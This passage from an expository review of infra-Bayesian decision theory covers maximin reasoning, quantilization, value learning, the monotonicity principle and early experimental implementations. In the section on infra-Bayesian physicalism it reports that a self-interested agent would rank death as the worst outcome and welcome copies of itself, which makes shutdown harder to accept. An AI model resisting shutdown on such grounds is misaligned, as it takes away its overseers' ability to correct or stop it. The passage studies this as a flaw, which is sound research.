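Repetition helps much more. Over 10,000 rounds, the original form of the elimination algorithm begins with the narrow set, because that set has the higher value. If the coin is fair, the agent almost certainly keeps accepting and makes about 500 on average. If the probability of heads is 0.42, the agent drops the narrow set after about 2,600 rounds, having lost about 77 instead of the 300 it would have lost by never learning. Exp3, which uses no hypotheses, would also do well here because there are only two options. So the width of the set matters most when experience can't correct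 it in time, which happens in one-time decisions and in problems with too many actions, or effects too lasting, for methods like Exp3.

Someone still has to supply the candidate sets. Aryal and colleagues told an agent that one arm of a slot machine would pay out between 30% and 70% of the time and the other between 40% and 80%, with rates that an unknown mechanism could reset every round. The agent always pulled the second arm, which guaranteed a payout rate of at least 40%. Aryal and colleagues point out that it would not switch even if the first arm kept paying more, since the mechanism might lower that arm's rate once the agent switched. That reasoning is sound if the intervals are right, and in their experiment they always were. If the second arm paid out only 20% of the time, the agent would still keep pulling it, because no observation could lead it to revise the intervals.

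Data can help choose the set. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) proposes inferring a credal set from several training sets, whose differences show how much the source of the data varies. For example, an agent might record the frequency of heads at five casinos, find that it ranges from 0.48 to 0.52, and use that range as its credal set. These records are relevant to a sixth casino only if its coins come from a similar source, which the records can't establish.

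Kosoy and Pathak let the learner widen its set during play. Their simplest algorithm starts with a small region of average outcomes it treats as possible. It plays one action for a block of rounds and averages the results. If the average lies outside the region, the algorithm expands the region to include it. Because the region starts too small, its worst case is too favourable, so the learner tries actions that look better than they are until the results correct the region. The learner may never discover everything the adversary could do, but it doesn't need to know about options the adversary never uses. The designer still has to know that linear equations relate actions to average outcomes, and how many equations there are. If the relationship is curved, the truth may again lie outside every hypothesis.

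An agnostic guarantee, such as the one for adversarial bandits, needs no true hypothesis. But Kosoy and Pathak point out that such guarantees are hard to get when there are many strategies or when actions have lasting effects, so in many of these problems any guarantee requires their assumption.

### Uncertainty about what to value

So far the agent has known its reward function, but a designer may be as unsure of the right goals as of the facts. Appel (2023), in *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, applies the maximin rule to a set of utility functions. An infrafunction rates a random choice among options, described by a distribution μ, by its lowest expected utility over the set:

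score of μ = min over V in the set of E_μ[V]

Appel proves that these scores match the concave functions of μ that meet a mild continuity condition. Each such function corresponds to exactly one closed convex set of utility functions that also includes every continuous function at least as high everywhere as one of its members. The theorem mirrors the one that describes an infradistribution as a concave function of rewards.

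Appel's motive was a problem with AI designs that use randomisation for safety. With a single utility function, a random mixture of options is optimal only if every option in it is optimal. An agent that can rewrite itself would therefore remove any randomisation that sometimes led it to a worse option. With a set of utility functions, a mixture can be strictly better than every option in it, as the coin toss was for Ellsberg's second urn.

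The main application is quantilization, a rule for pursuing a goal only moderately hard. A quantilizer starts from a reference distribution ν over actions, such as the actions a human might take. It keeps the best few per cent according to a utility function *U* and picks at random among them in proportion to ν. Jessica Taylor and Kosoy had already shown that this is the maximin choice when the true utility function *V* can be anything whose average distance from *U*, weighted by ν, is at most ε. The score of μ is then

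E_μ[U] − ε × (the largest value of μ/ν)

The penalty arises because Murphy uses his limited error budget to lower the utility of the actions that the agent has made most likely relative to ν, where each unit of error does the most damage.

Suppose ν gives equal probability to 100 actions, *U* rates them 1.00, 0.99, 0.98 and so on down to 0.01, and ε is 0.005:

| The agent picks at random from | Expected value of *U* | Largest value of μ/ν | Penalty | Guaranteed expected utility |
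|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best action only | 1.000 | 100 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| The best 10 | 0.955 | 10 | 0.050 | 0.905 |
| All 100 | 0.505 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.500 |

The best choice is to randomise among the top ten. Appel extends the result to other ways of measuring the distance between *U* and *V*. With a root-mean-square distance, the agent favours actions in proportion to how far *U* exceeds a threshold. If the distance is the largest error, the agent takes the best action that ν allows.

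Appel also proves that such an agent can update its infrafunction on what it observes without ever preferring, by its original standard, to replace the updated infrafunction with another. As with beliefs, the update depends on what the agent would have done if it had observed something else.

These results assume the right utility function is in the set. If the average error is 0.02 instead of 0.005, picking from the top ten guarantees only 0.955 − 10 × 0.02 = 0.755. The loss is again proportional to the error, but the error has no natural limit, because a disaster can be worse than the scale of *U* allows for. Suppose one of the top ten actions is really worth −999. The average error is then about 10, which is about 2,000 times the assumed bound. The agent picks that action a tenth of the time, so it loses about 100 in expectation.

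A reader of *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* similarly objected that Appel had hidden most of the difficulty in the bound. If the bound holds, an ordinary quantilizer is already safe from plans that build a dangerous successor, because such plans must be rare under ν. But to establish the bound by experiment, designers would have to sample the reference agent's behaviour many times, including its most dangerous behaviour. Another reader suggested using human behaviour as the reference, but conceded that designers would have only a trained approximation of it. The objection doesn't affect Appel's theorems, but it does mean that designers can't determine from them whether a particular utility function is accurate enough to use.

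### Can an infra-Bayesian agent learn what people want?

In May 2023, Roger Dearnaley asked on LessWrong whether infra-Bayesianism applies to value learning, in which an AI is initially unsure what people want and learns it from evidence. He suggested treating the human utility function as an unknown part of the environment, so that Murphy would choose the worst one compatible with the evidence. He then asked whether such an agent would study human values to reduce Murphy's options, or would consider the research pointless because Murphy would always choose the worst option left.

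A small example shows that the research can be worthwhile. Suppose people want either tea or coffee. Serving the right drink is worth 1, serving the wrong one 0, and serving water 0.6 in either case. Without asking, the agent serves water and is guaranteed 0.6. If asking reduces the payoff by 0.1 and always gets a true answer, the agent can guarantee 0.9 by asking and then serving what people say they want. Murphy still chooses the preference, but the agent can now respond to it.

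This works only if the agent's hypotheses connect the answers with the preferences. If Murphy can choose the answers freely, asking wastes 0.1. If the agent believes that answers are right at least 90% of the time, asking guarantees 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so it asks. But if people actually answer correctly only 70% of the time, it gets 0.6, which is no more than it would get by serving water. If they are right less often than that, it does worse.

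Another difficulty, raised in a reply to Dearnaley, is that the utility function that leads a worst-case agent to behave well may look strange to people, because the agent combines it with pessimistic reasoning that they don't share. That would make it harder for people to inspect and correct what the AI has learned about their values. Dearnaley answered that the utility function of an AI that had made good progress should make sense to people, since it is meant to rank outcomes, and gambles over outcomes, as they do. Both points can be right. A function that ranks gambles as people do would make sense to them, but an agent that applied the maximin rule to it might still choose differently from people who assume that some of what they can't control will turn out well.

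## Is planning for the worst case too pessimistic?

Critics of the maximin rule think that an agent should not plan as if everything outside its control will go as badly as it can. They argue that the worst case can be arbitrarily far from the likely one, and that most environments contain nobody trying to make things go wrong. A maximin agent would then give up reward in ordinary conditions to protect itself against an adversary who is seldom there.

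Both premises are true, but the second helps the Bayesian less than it seems to, because an environment can mislead a learner without being hostile. A Bayesian can discard a hypothesis for getting one probability wrong even though it gets the important one right, as in the earlier example with three outcomes. On AXRP, Kosoy describes the same failure in an agent that sees a sequence of bits and may never learn the pattern in the even bits if no hypothesis fits the odd ones. An infra-Bayesian can avoid this with a hypothesis about the even bits alone.

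Caution can still lose the agent a lot when a hypothesis leaves many possibilities open, because the worst of them may be far below what the agent could have had. Aryal and colleagues have measured this loss in simulations.

### Strokes and meteors

A reader of the 2020 introduction pointed out that, in the worst case, a person has a fatal stroke in the next few seconds, yet nobody chooses a policy for how well it does then. Kosoy replied that an infra-Bayesian agent doesn't either, because it has a prior over many partial hypotheses. One of them can put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and the agent would learn this hypothesis and plan accordingly. It assumes the worst "only of that which is not only unknown but unknowable". She compared this to logic, where a theorem holds in every model of a theory. An agent that plans for the worst model makes every gain it can prove is available.

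A stroke that would kill the agent whatever it did is no problem for the theory, because it leaves the order of the agent's policies unchanged. Disasters that the agent could avoid by giving something up are a problem. Suppose that an ordinary day is worth 1 without a stroke and 0 with one, while a day in a hospital bed is worth 0.6 either way. If the agent's only hypothesis leaves the chance of a stroke open, it stays in bed. If it also gives weight *w* to the hypothesis that the chance is at most 1 in 1,000, the ordinary day scores 0.999*w* and the bed still scores 0.6, so the agent gets up only if *w* is above about 60%.

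So the reassuring hypothesis has to be in the class and carry enough weight. Kosoy expects learning to help with the weight. But a fatal stroke is a trap, and the learning theorems exclude traps. The agent can't find out by trial and error that strokes are rare. It would have to learn from other people's strokes, which requires another hypothesis linking its own risk to theirs. The learning theorems can apply to harms the agent can survive and undo.

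The agent assumes the worst about whatever its hypotheses leave open. That includes both what is unknowable and things that an agent with a richer class of hypotheses could learn. Matolcsi suspects that an infra-Bayesian agent would need unfeasibly detailed hypotheses to do well. Infra-Bayesians make a similar complaint about complete descriptions of the world.

Another reader in the 2020 discussion imagined a gambler at a slot machine in a building that a meteor might hit at any moment, and suggested that the gambler should simply leave the meteor out of the calculation. The reply was that a weighted prior has much the same effect, since a hypothesis under which every action scores the same drops out of the choice. This applies equally to a "meteor of bliss" that makes everything wonderful forever. The reader objected that some actions keep their value when a meteor is coming, such as saying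 tearful goodbyes. Some illustrative numbers show how much this matters:

| Plan for the evening | No meteor | Meteor | Guaranteed if the meteor is left open | Score with 5% weight on "the meteor is left open" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play the machine | 0.700 | 0 | 0 | 0.665 |
| Say goodbyes | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Phone parents, then play | 0.699 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.667 |

An agent with full Knightian uncertainty about the meteor spends the evening on goodbyes, while an agent that gives 95% of its weight to a normal evening makes one phone call and then plays. The open hypothesis still influences the second agent, but only towards precautions that would make a normal evening only slightly worse.

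### One choice under four rules

Weights on hypotheses do nothing about uncertainty within a single hypothesis. Suppose that an agent can take a sure reward of 0.40 or an option whose expected reward may be anything from 0.39 to 0.90. Maximin compares 0.40 with 0.39 and takes the sure reward. Decision theorists have proposed several other rules for such cases:

- **Minimax regret**, Savage's rule, chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.
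- **Hurwicz's rule**, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, scores each option by a weighted average of its highest and lowest expected rewards, with a weight *t* on the highest.
- **E-admissibility**, which the philosopher Isaac Levi introduced, permits any option that has the highest expected reward under at least one distribution in the set.

| Rule | Sure reward | Uncertain option | Choice |
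|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin (higher is better) | 0.40 | 0.39 | Sure reward |
| Minimax regret (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.01 | Uncertain option |
| Hurwicz with *t* = 0.1 (higher is better) | 0.40 | 0.441 | Uncertain option |
| E-admissibility | Best if the other is worth less than 0.40 | Best if it is worth more than 0.40 | Either |

Maximin gives up as much as 0.50 here to avoid a possible loss of 0.01. The critics are right that this is excessive when an agent chooses only once and knows nothing more.

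Each rival rule has its own defects, however. Under minimax regret, adding an option that the agent won't choose can change its choice between two others. Suppose a third option is worth 1 when the uncertain option is at its lowest and 0 when the uncertain option is at its highest. With this option added, the largest regret is 0.60 for the sure reward, 0.61 for the uncertain option and 0.90 for the third option, so the agent switches to the sure reward. Maximin scores each option without reference to the others, so adding an option can't change how it ranks the existing ones.

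Savage's rule also has defenders in reinforcement learning. In *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023) let an imaginary opponent choose the agent's prior. They point out that an unrestricted opponent could choose a prior under which all rewards are zero, which gives the agent no guidance on how to act. They therefore measure regret instead, and find that the resulting policies are more robust than policies based on a uniform prior. But their opponent picks the environment's rules only once, while Murphy can pick a different distribution every round. When Murphy can do this and actions have lasting effects, competing with the best choice in hindsight becomes intractable.

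An infra-Bayesian agent applies maximin within each hypothesis, and its designers want it to have low robust regret across hypotheses.

Under Hurwicz's rule, the agent prefers the uncertain option whenever *t* is above about 0.02, but nothing in the problem determines *t*, and an agent that counts the best case no longer secures the highest reward it could guarantee. E-admissibility permits both options, so the agent needs a second rule to choose between them. E-admissibility does forbid some choices, however. Suppose that an agent can have $45 for certain or a $100 bet on either colour from Ellsberg's urn II, where the chance of red is between 30% and 70%. Without a coin to toss, a maximin agent takes the $45. E-admissibility forbids this, because whatever the urn contains, at least one of the two bets has an expected value of $50 or more. The agent can avoid the problem by tossing a coin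 to choose the colour, and when an agent can randomise freely, the minimax theorem ensures that its maximin choice is E-admissible.

A richer class of hypotheses avoids much of the loss that worst-case planning causes in the original example. Suppose the agent adds the hypothesis that the uncertain option is worth at least 0.60. In a single choice, a 5% weight on this hypothesis is enough to make the agent take the option. In a game of 10,000 rounds, the elimination algorithm tries the new hypothesis first because it has the higher value. If the option actually yields 0.39, the agent gives up on it after about 209 rounds, having lost about 2 in total. If it yields 0.80, the agent stays with it and gets about 4,000 more than it would have from the sure reward.

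### Which rules can a learner use?

Kosoy has also suggested judging a decision rule by whether an agent that follows it can learn. In her set-up, a hypothesis and a policy together determine a credal set over short stretches of history, with later stretches counting for less. A decision rule is any continuous function that gives each such set a score. Learnability has its usual meaning, except that regret is measured in this score instead of expected reward.

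Maximin passes this test for worlds with finitely many states in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. Hurwicz's rule passes it too, for every *t* from 0 to 1. Any rule that never lowers its score when a credal set grows also seems to pass. But such a rule amounts to assuming that nature cooperates with the agent, and Kosoy does not find these rules very interesting. Many natural candidates fail. For example, a rule that adds two maximin scores for different reward functions is not learnable in general.

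It is an open problem whether any other rules pass. If none do, Kosoy thinks this would be a new kind of justification for maximin, since as far as she knows no axiomatic theorem about rational choice has used learnability as a condition. Even then, Hurwicz's rule would still allow an agent to be slightly less pessimistic.

A new rule would also need a new treatment of predictors. The Nirvana trick works because Murphy avoids outcomes that are good for the agent. According to a reply in the 2020 discussion, if the agent assumed the best case instead, contradicting a prediction would have to send it to hell rather than Nirvana.

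### The monotonicity principle

Pessimism has stranger effects on an agent that cares about things it can't observe. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) extends the theory to agents that treat themselves as part of the physical universe. An ordinary agent's hypotheses describe its own observations, which makes some absurd ideas look simple. "The laws of physics change when every pixel of my camera goes black" is a short addition to such a hypothesis, even though a towel over a camera is not a special arrangement of particles. A physicalist hypothesis describes the universe from the outside, and the agent searches that universe for places where its own program is running.

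The agent then cares about which programs the universe runs, including those that make up people's minds. An operation called the bridge transform works out which programs are running from the agent's beliefs about physics and about the results of programs. It can establish that a program is running, but never that one isn't. A closer look at the world might always reveal finer structure that runs more programs, and Kosoy and Appel wanted new detail to narrow the possibilities, never to widen them. Murphy can therefore add any program to the universe, but he can't remove one that the agent knows is there.

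Matolcsi illustrates the result with an agent that can get a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing him for a hundred years. Say the ice cream is worth 1 and the torture −10. In this theory, running exactly the same experience twice counts the same as running it once.

| What the agent brings about | Value if nothing else is running | Lowest value that Murphy can arrange |
|---|---|---|
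| Nothing | 0 | −10 |
| The ice cream | 1 | −9 |
| The torture | −10 | −10 |
| Both | −9 | −9 |

Suppose ice cream is available only together with torture. An infra-Bayesian physicalist takes both, because the worst case it plans for already includes the torture somewhere in the universe, and adding it makes that case no worse. Under this monotonicity principle, the agent acts as if no event had negative value.

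Kosoy and Appel show that an agent that cares only about its own experiences must treat death as the worst possible outcome and always welcome extra copies of itself. They note that this makes it harder to get such an agent to accept being shut down. They also admit that people seem to have coherent preferences that violate the principle, since we can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing.

They offer four possible responses, roughly in order of plausibility. The first is that perfect physicalists may have to obey the principle, but humans don't, because they did not evolve to be physicalists. The second is that the formalism may contain a mistake. The third is that an agent may never be certain that death is the end, since it has never died before, and giving an afterlife some probability would lead the agent to rank death above the worst outcome. The fourth is to accept the principle,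 odd as it is. One reader defended the fourth by suggesting that evolution gave people an intense aversion to suffering because suffering usually threatened their survival, and that preferring non-existence is a side effect. But explaining where a preference came from does not show that it is mistaken.

A year later, Kosoy called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the formalism and wrote that every solution she knew required accepting a strange philosophical conclusion.

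### Does the problem reach beyond physicalism?

Matolcsi argued in April 2023 that the principle follows from infra-Bayesianism, given two assumptions. The first is that the badness of torturing identical copies of a person in the same way grows more slowly than the number of copies. He finds this plausible because a simulation of torture doesn't seem twice as bad if the computer runs every step twice as a check, or if its wires are wider. The second is that the agent leaves open what happens in places it can't observe, such as the inside of quarks. Murphy can then fill those places with enormous numbers of copies of every possible torture.

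Suppose that the badness of *n* copies of the torture is 10 × √n. With a million hidden copies, one more makes the world worse by only 0.005. The ice cream is still worth 1, because Murphy has no reason to hide copies of it. A Bayesian may also believe that a vast universe contains many copies of everything, but it has no reason to expect more hidden torture than hidden ice cream, so it still refuses.

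The argument fails if badness is proportional to the number of copies, and Matolcsi accepts this as a way out. It would suit ordinary infra-Bayesian agents better than physicalist ones, since physicalism relies on a strong version of the first assumption. Matolcsi still thinks the problem points to a serious weakness, because a good decision theory should accommodate a common moral intuition.

Kosoy's main reply is that the conclusion depends on Knightian uncertainty so broad that anything might be running somewhere. Physicalism assumes this to get mathematical properties that she conjectures are important for learning, though nobody knows whether they are necessary. She is right that an ordinary infra-Bayesian doesn't have to make this assumption. The agent in the example refuses if its hypothesis allows at most 24 hidden copies, or if it puts a weight of a little over 10% on the hypothesis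 that there are none. However, it can't acquire that weight from experience. It can look round a room and learn that some law keeps Murphy from breaking the chairs, but by assumption it can't look inside quarks, so whether it tortures someone for an ice cream depends on the prior its designers gave it.

She has also suggested that an AI that obeyed the principle might not create much suffering, because it would produce more value by spending the resources on happiness. In the table, torture adds nothing to the guaranteed value, so an agent that could make a second child happy with the same effort would do that instead. Matolcsi strongly opposes this reasoning, and his example shows that it offers little protection, because the agent has no objection to suffering that is a by-product of something good. Kosoy adds that she is only pointing out directions for research, not proposing to build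 a sovereign AI on the first philosophical assumptions that occurred to her.

### A version without the principle

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) presents a revised bridge transform, with mathematics by Kosoy, that removes the monotonicity principle. A computation counts as running if the history of the physical universe determines its result. For example, 7 × 9 counts as running if anyone has ever worked it out, typed it into a functioning calculator or arranged 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

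The original transform always allows for the possibility that every computation is running. The new one, which Ogren calls conservative, starts from the possibilities in which as little as possible is running, then adds those that consistency requires. A hypothesis can now imply that a particular program is not running, so Murphy is no longer free to place hidden torture anywhere. A selfish agent with several copies also has more freedom in what it values, whereas the original theory let it care only about its best-off copy.

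The conservative transform loses the property that led Kosoy and Appel to accept the principle. Suppose there is a single program with two possible results, and the physical world has only one possible state. Under the transform, an agent that knows nothing about the result concludes that the program is not running. If it then narrows its beliefs to "the result is 1", it concludes that the program is running, so more information has added a possibility it had ruled out instead of removing some.

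In 2021, Kosoy and Appel considered nearly the same repair and described it as easy, but expected it to somehow damage the agent's ability to learn. Nobody has yet shown whether it does, because, according to Ogren, physicalist agents still lack a learning theory, including a suitable definition of regret.

### Worlds that are worse than random

Dearnaley, who asked whether infra-Bayesianism applies to value learning, likes pessimism for a different reason and has a different worry about it. He thinks Murphy captures some general facts about acting under uncertainty. People have arranged most everyday things, such as cities, to work well, and living bodies are just as finely organised, so random changes usually make them worse. An agent that searches for the best option also tends to pick one whose value it has overestimated, which is called the optimiser's curse.

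These facts have exceptions. A student who gets every question wrong on a test with five choices per question could raise their score from 0% to an average of 20% by guessing. Meteorites falling on a minefield would destroy some mines. In the extreme case, if a powerful enemy had arranged a world to contain as much suffering as possible, almost any sabotage would improve it. Dearnaley argues that an infra-Bayesian agent would have exactly the wrong intuitions about such a world, and that this could be extremely dangerous.

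Suppose a completely random world has a value of 0, the enemy's world has a value of −90, and the agent knows only that sabotage would lead to something between −100 and 0. Under the maximin rule, the agent leaves the enemy's world alone, because sabotage could lead to −100. Defenders of the rule can answer that the agent is missing a hypothesis about what sabotage does. If it knows that random damage moves such a world at least a tenth of the way towards 0, sabotage guarantees at least −81, so the agent chooses sabotage. The agent needs no extra hypothesis for the test, because picking answers at random guarantees an average of 20% whatever the correct answers are. Dearnaley's objection therefore applies to an agent that knows how bad its world is but not how disruption would affect it.

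Dearnaley proposes "Meso-Bayesianism", in which Murphy pushes everything towards the value of the random world instead of the lowest value. Murphy would then help the agent against anyone trying to build a hell. Dearnaley says he doesn't know how this would affect the theory's proofs. The change would remove the guarantee that makes maximin attractive, because the agent's policy could do worse than the score the agent had assigned it, even in an environment that satisfied the agent's hypothesis.

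### Would capable agents reason this way?

Kosoy has called infra-Bayesian physicalism her best guess about what all sufficiently advanced minds eventually become. Matolcsi doubts it, partly because he takes the monotonicity principle as a sign of a deeper problem with maximin. A commenter on one of his posts argued that an agent that meets few adversaries in training should do better as a Bayesian, so training should produce Bayesians.

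Matolcsi expects Kosoy to reply that agents can't really be Bayesian, because no agent has hypotheses that describe the whole world. Matolcsi thinks they can't really be infra-Bayesian either, since infra-Bayesian hypotheses would also need too much detail, and that real agents will at best approximate one or the other. In his view, infra-Bayesianism would require less detail but would be unnecessarily paranoid.

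Matolcsi also questions how much we would learn if people did approximate the theory. We can learn something about strong chess players by studying perfect play, because they come close to it. But he suggests that Napoleon was a Bayesian or an infra-Bayesian only in a weak sense, and that understanding the difference between the two would not have helped British generals predict his movements. Matolcsi grants that preparing for the worst seems to be a fairly important part of how people decide.

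An infra-Bayesian with enough computing power plans ahead and won't accept a series of deals that leaves it worse off than doing nothing. So one familiar argument that capable agents must become Bayesians has little force against it. That argument holds that non-Bayesians will accept a series of bets that together guarantee a loss, and that competition will weed them out. If an infra-Bayesian does not know whether a probability is above or below one half, it may refuse to bet at even odds on either side, as people often do.

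Kosoy designed physicalism mainly to stop agents from treating their own observations as special, but it also turned out to address several other problems, such as how an agent can care about things it doesn't observe. Ogren takes this as evidence that the framework captures something deep about agency, and on that basis speculates that AI systems may converge on behaving like physicalist agents. Addressing many problems is a reason to keep studying the framework, but it is weak evidence about what training will produce, because training rewards an agent for performing well, whether or not its reasoning also solves philosophical problems.

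## Can the framework be used in practice?

For its first five years, infra-Bayesianism consisted mostly of definitions and theorems. In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues presented what they call the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner, and a workshop at that year's Reinforcement Learning Conference accepted their paper. Their agent handles problems that have finitely many outcomes and are stateless, meaning that every round offers the same choice and actions don't affect later rounds.

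### How the program stores a set of beliefs

An infradistribution contains infinitely many a-measures, so no program can list them all. The program stores only the extreme points, which are like the corners of a polygon, because mixtures of other members never change the worst case. For an urn in which the chance of drawing red is between 0.3 and 0.7, it stores the distributions for 0.3 and 0.7. Updating creates no new extreme points, so the list doesn't grow during play.

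The program also needs a short way to record the past. With two arms that either pay or don't, there are more than 10^60 possible histories of 100 rounds. If each arm has a fixed payout rate, the order of the results doesn't matter, and the program needs only the number of pulls and wins for each arm. After 100 rounds, there are 176,851 possible combinations of these counts.

In each round, the agent considers a list of policies, some of which choose randomly between actions. It computes each policy's lowest expected reward over the stored corners, follows the policy for which this value is highest, and updates its beliefs on what it observes.

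### Three experiments with predictable answers

In the first experiment, Aryal and colleagues checked the code by giving an infra-Bayesian agent a single a-measure containing the same hypotheses that an ordinary Bayesian agent used. They ran both agents on four two-armed slot machines. With the same random numbers, the two agents behaved identically, as the theory requires.

The second was the experiment described earlier, in which the first arm's payout rate varied within 30–70% and the second arm's within 40–80%. The agent always pulled the second arm. Its regret is at most 0.3 a round, when the first arm pays 70% and the second pays 40%. A Bayesian that always pulls the first arm can have a regret of 0.5 a round, when the first arm pays 30% and the second pays 80%.

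This comparison favors the infra-Bayesian agent, because each Bayesian agent in it started out certain of one pair of rates. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the permitted rates would also have chosen the second arm. An agent could limit regret better than the maximin rule does by pulling the first arm at random 37.5% of the time. Its regret would then be at most 0.1875 a round, provided that the rates did not respond to its random draws. A maximin agent doesn't do this because its guaranteed reward would fall from 0.4 to 0.3625 a round.

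The third experiment was Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor. The agent could one-box with any probability, and the predictor could see that probability but not the final choice. In 1,000 episodes at each level of accuracy, the agent one-boxed when the predictor's accuracy was above the 55% threshold calculated earlier and two-boxed when it was below, as the best policy does.

However, the designers had given the agent the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and Murphy had no choices to make. The agent only had to calculate the ordinary expected reward of each policy, and an updateless agent with the same information would have made the same choices. The experiment supports choosing whole policies, but it doesn't test the use of sets of distributions.

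Choosing whole policies matters in practice. Aryal and colleagues cite a 2021 result by James Bell and colleagues about ordinary reinforcement learners that estimate the value of each action separately. When the environment responds to such an agent's policy, the agent can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy, roughly one it has no reason to leave once the environment has adjusted to it, and the best policy may not be ratifiable. A more demanding test would require the infra-Bayesian agent to learn how the predictor works while playing.

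### The trap bandit

The fourth experiment does involve learning. One arm gives a reward of 1 on 70% of pulls and the other on 30%, and the agent doesn't know which is which. A safe world has only these rewards, but in a risky world the 70% arm also has a small chance on each pull of giving −1,000. Aryal and colleagues call this a trap, although it isn't one in the learning-theory sense, since the agent can switch arms and keep playing after a large loss.

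The infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary prior probabilities for which arm paid more, but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world was safe or risky. The Bayesian agents had a prior probability for risk as well. All the agents in the table are greedy, meaning that they always take the action that currently looks best:

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
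|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, 99% sure of risk | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, 1% sure of risk | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, 1% sure of risk | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

These figures fit a game of 100 rounds with a 1% chance of disaster on each pull of the dangerous arm. In a risky world, each such pull loses 10 on average from disasters and gains 0.4, so it adds 9.6 to the regret. The infra-Bayesian agent's median regret there corresponds to one pull of the dangerous arm. The Bayesian that was nearly certain of safety pulled it about 63 times in the median run, because it found that this arm gave a higher reward and had little reason to switch until a disaster occurred. A Bayesian with the same prior did little better when it explored by Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random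 from the posterior and acts on it. Its median regret was 595.2.

In safe worlds, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to the regret, so a regret of 39.6 means that the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the worse arm in 99 rounds out of 100. It learned which arm paid more and then avoided it. No policy does better in a risky world than in the corresponding safe one, so Murphy always chooses the risky world, and the agent behaves like a Bayesian that is certain the world is risky. This is why its results in risky worlds match those of the Bayesian with the 99% prior.

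The infra-Bayesian agent outperforms a Bayesian only when the Bayesian is wrongly confident of safety. If the chance of risk is α, the dangerous arm is worth 0.7 − 10α per pull and the other is worth 0.3, so the two are equal when α is 4%. A Bayesian that started with even odds on safe and risky would therefore also have avoided the dangerous arm.

This protection is still useful, because a designer might not know whether the chance of risk is 1% or 10%, and the infra-Bayesian agent didn't need the number. It gave up about 39 points in a typical safe world and avoided a loss of about 600 in a typical risky one. The designer could make it less cautious by giving some weight to the separate hypothesis that the world is safe, but would then have to choose a number, as a Bayesian does. The agent would take the higher-reward arm only if that weight were above 96%.

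None of the experiments includes an adversarial bandit algorithm such as Exp3, which would have been a natural comparison on the machine with changing rates. In the trap bandit, Exp3's guarantee would be worthless. It bounds regret on the order of √(*KN*) times the range of the rewards. With two arms, 100 rounds and a range of about 1,000, that is about 14,000, which is more regret than any agent could incur in 100 rounds. When disasters are rare and games are short, an agent needs some hypothesis about the danger before encountering it.

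Aryal and colleagues also concede that their agent's regret is linear, meaning it grows in proportion to the number of rounds. This is not a failure by the standard of robust regret, because an agent that leaves open whether the world is risky can guarantee itself only about 0.3 per round in the trap bandit, and theirs gets that. But the main theorems are about learning which of several partial hypotheses to rely on, and none of the four experiments tests this.

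### Why larger problems are harder

Storing the corners works well when there are few of them, but their number can grow very quickly with the number of rounds. Suppose Murphy can set an arm's payout rate to anything between 0.3 and 0.7 before each round, depending on what has happened so far. If the agent's policy is fixed, Murphy may have to choose at 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 points over three rounds, one for each possible record of wins and losses. The set of distributions over complete histories then has 2^7 = 128 corners. With ten rounds there are 1,023 such points, and the number of corners has 308 digits. An agent with two actions has just as many deterministic policies to compare.

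Robust reinforcement learning avoids this explosion by working backwards one state at a time, as in the formula for robust Markov decision processes. Each step is easy. Suppose that an action can lead to three states, with values 0, 0.5 and 1:

| Next state's value | Lowest probability allowed | Highest probability allowed | Murphy's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
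| 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Murphy first gives every state its lowest probability, which leaves 0.4 to distribute. He puts as much of this as he can on the worst state and the rest on the next worst, so the action is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.45. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, one pass through the problem takes 10,000 calculations like this.

The slot machine with changing rates is a robust decision process with a single state, and the older method solves it by comparing 0.3 with 0.4. A designer who knows the ranges currently has little reason to use anything newer if nobody is trying to predict the agent. The extra machinery of infra-Bayesianism becomes relevant when the environment responds to the agent's policy, when Murphy's choices in different states are linked, or when the agent has to learn which set of distributions to trust. In these cases, the simple backward calculation fails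 or is not enough.

Hidden states make planning harder still. Kosoy notes that an infra-Bayesian learner needs hypotheses with hidden states to represent problems such as counterfactual mugging. Even when all the probabilities are known, planning with hidden states is PSPACE-hard, so computer scientists don't expect any algorithm to solve every case in a reasonable time. She regards this computational question as separate from the philosophical ones that Newcomb's problem raises, and it is, but anyone who wants to build such an agent has to deal with both.

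Learning adds a search over hypotheses. Kosoy based her algorithm IUCB on older optimistic methods. One of these, Confidence Ball, is for ordinary linear bandits, in which an arm's expected reward is a weighted sum of its features and the weights are unknown. It keeps an ellipsoid of plausible weights and searches for the arm and weights that give the highest expected reward. For any one arm, a formula gives the best weights directly.

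IUCB has to find the hypothesis and arm that give the highest reward when Murphy makes the reward as low as possible. If the possible average outcomes form a solid with flat faces, finding Murphy's best choice for one hypothesis and one arm is a linear programme, which computers solve quickly. The search over hypotheses is harder because the equations multiply the hypotheses' unknown parameters by the outcomes. But IUCB repeats this search only after it has gathered enough evidence to discard some hypotheses, not in every round.

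The regret theorems are also a poor guide to how such algorithms would perform over realistic periods. For Confidence Ball, with *D* features and rewards between −1 and 1, Kosoy quotes the bound

regret ≤ D × √(3072 N (ln N)³) + 2

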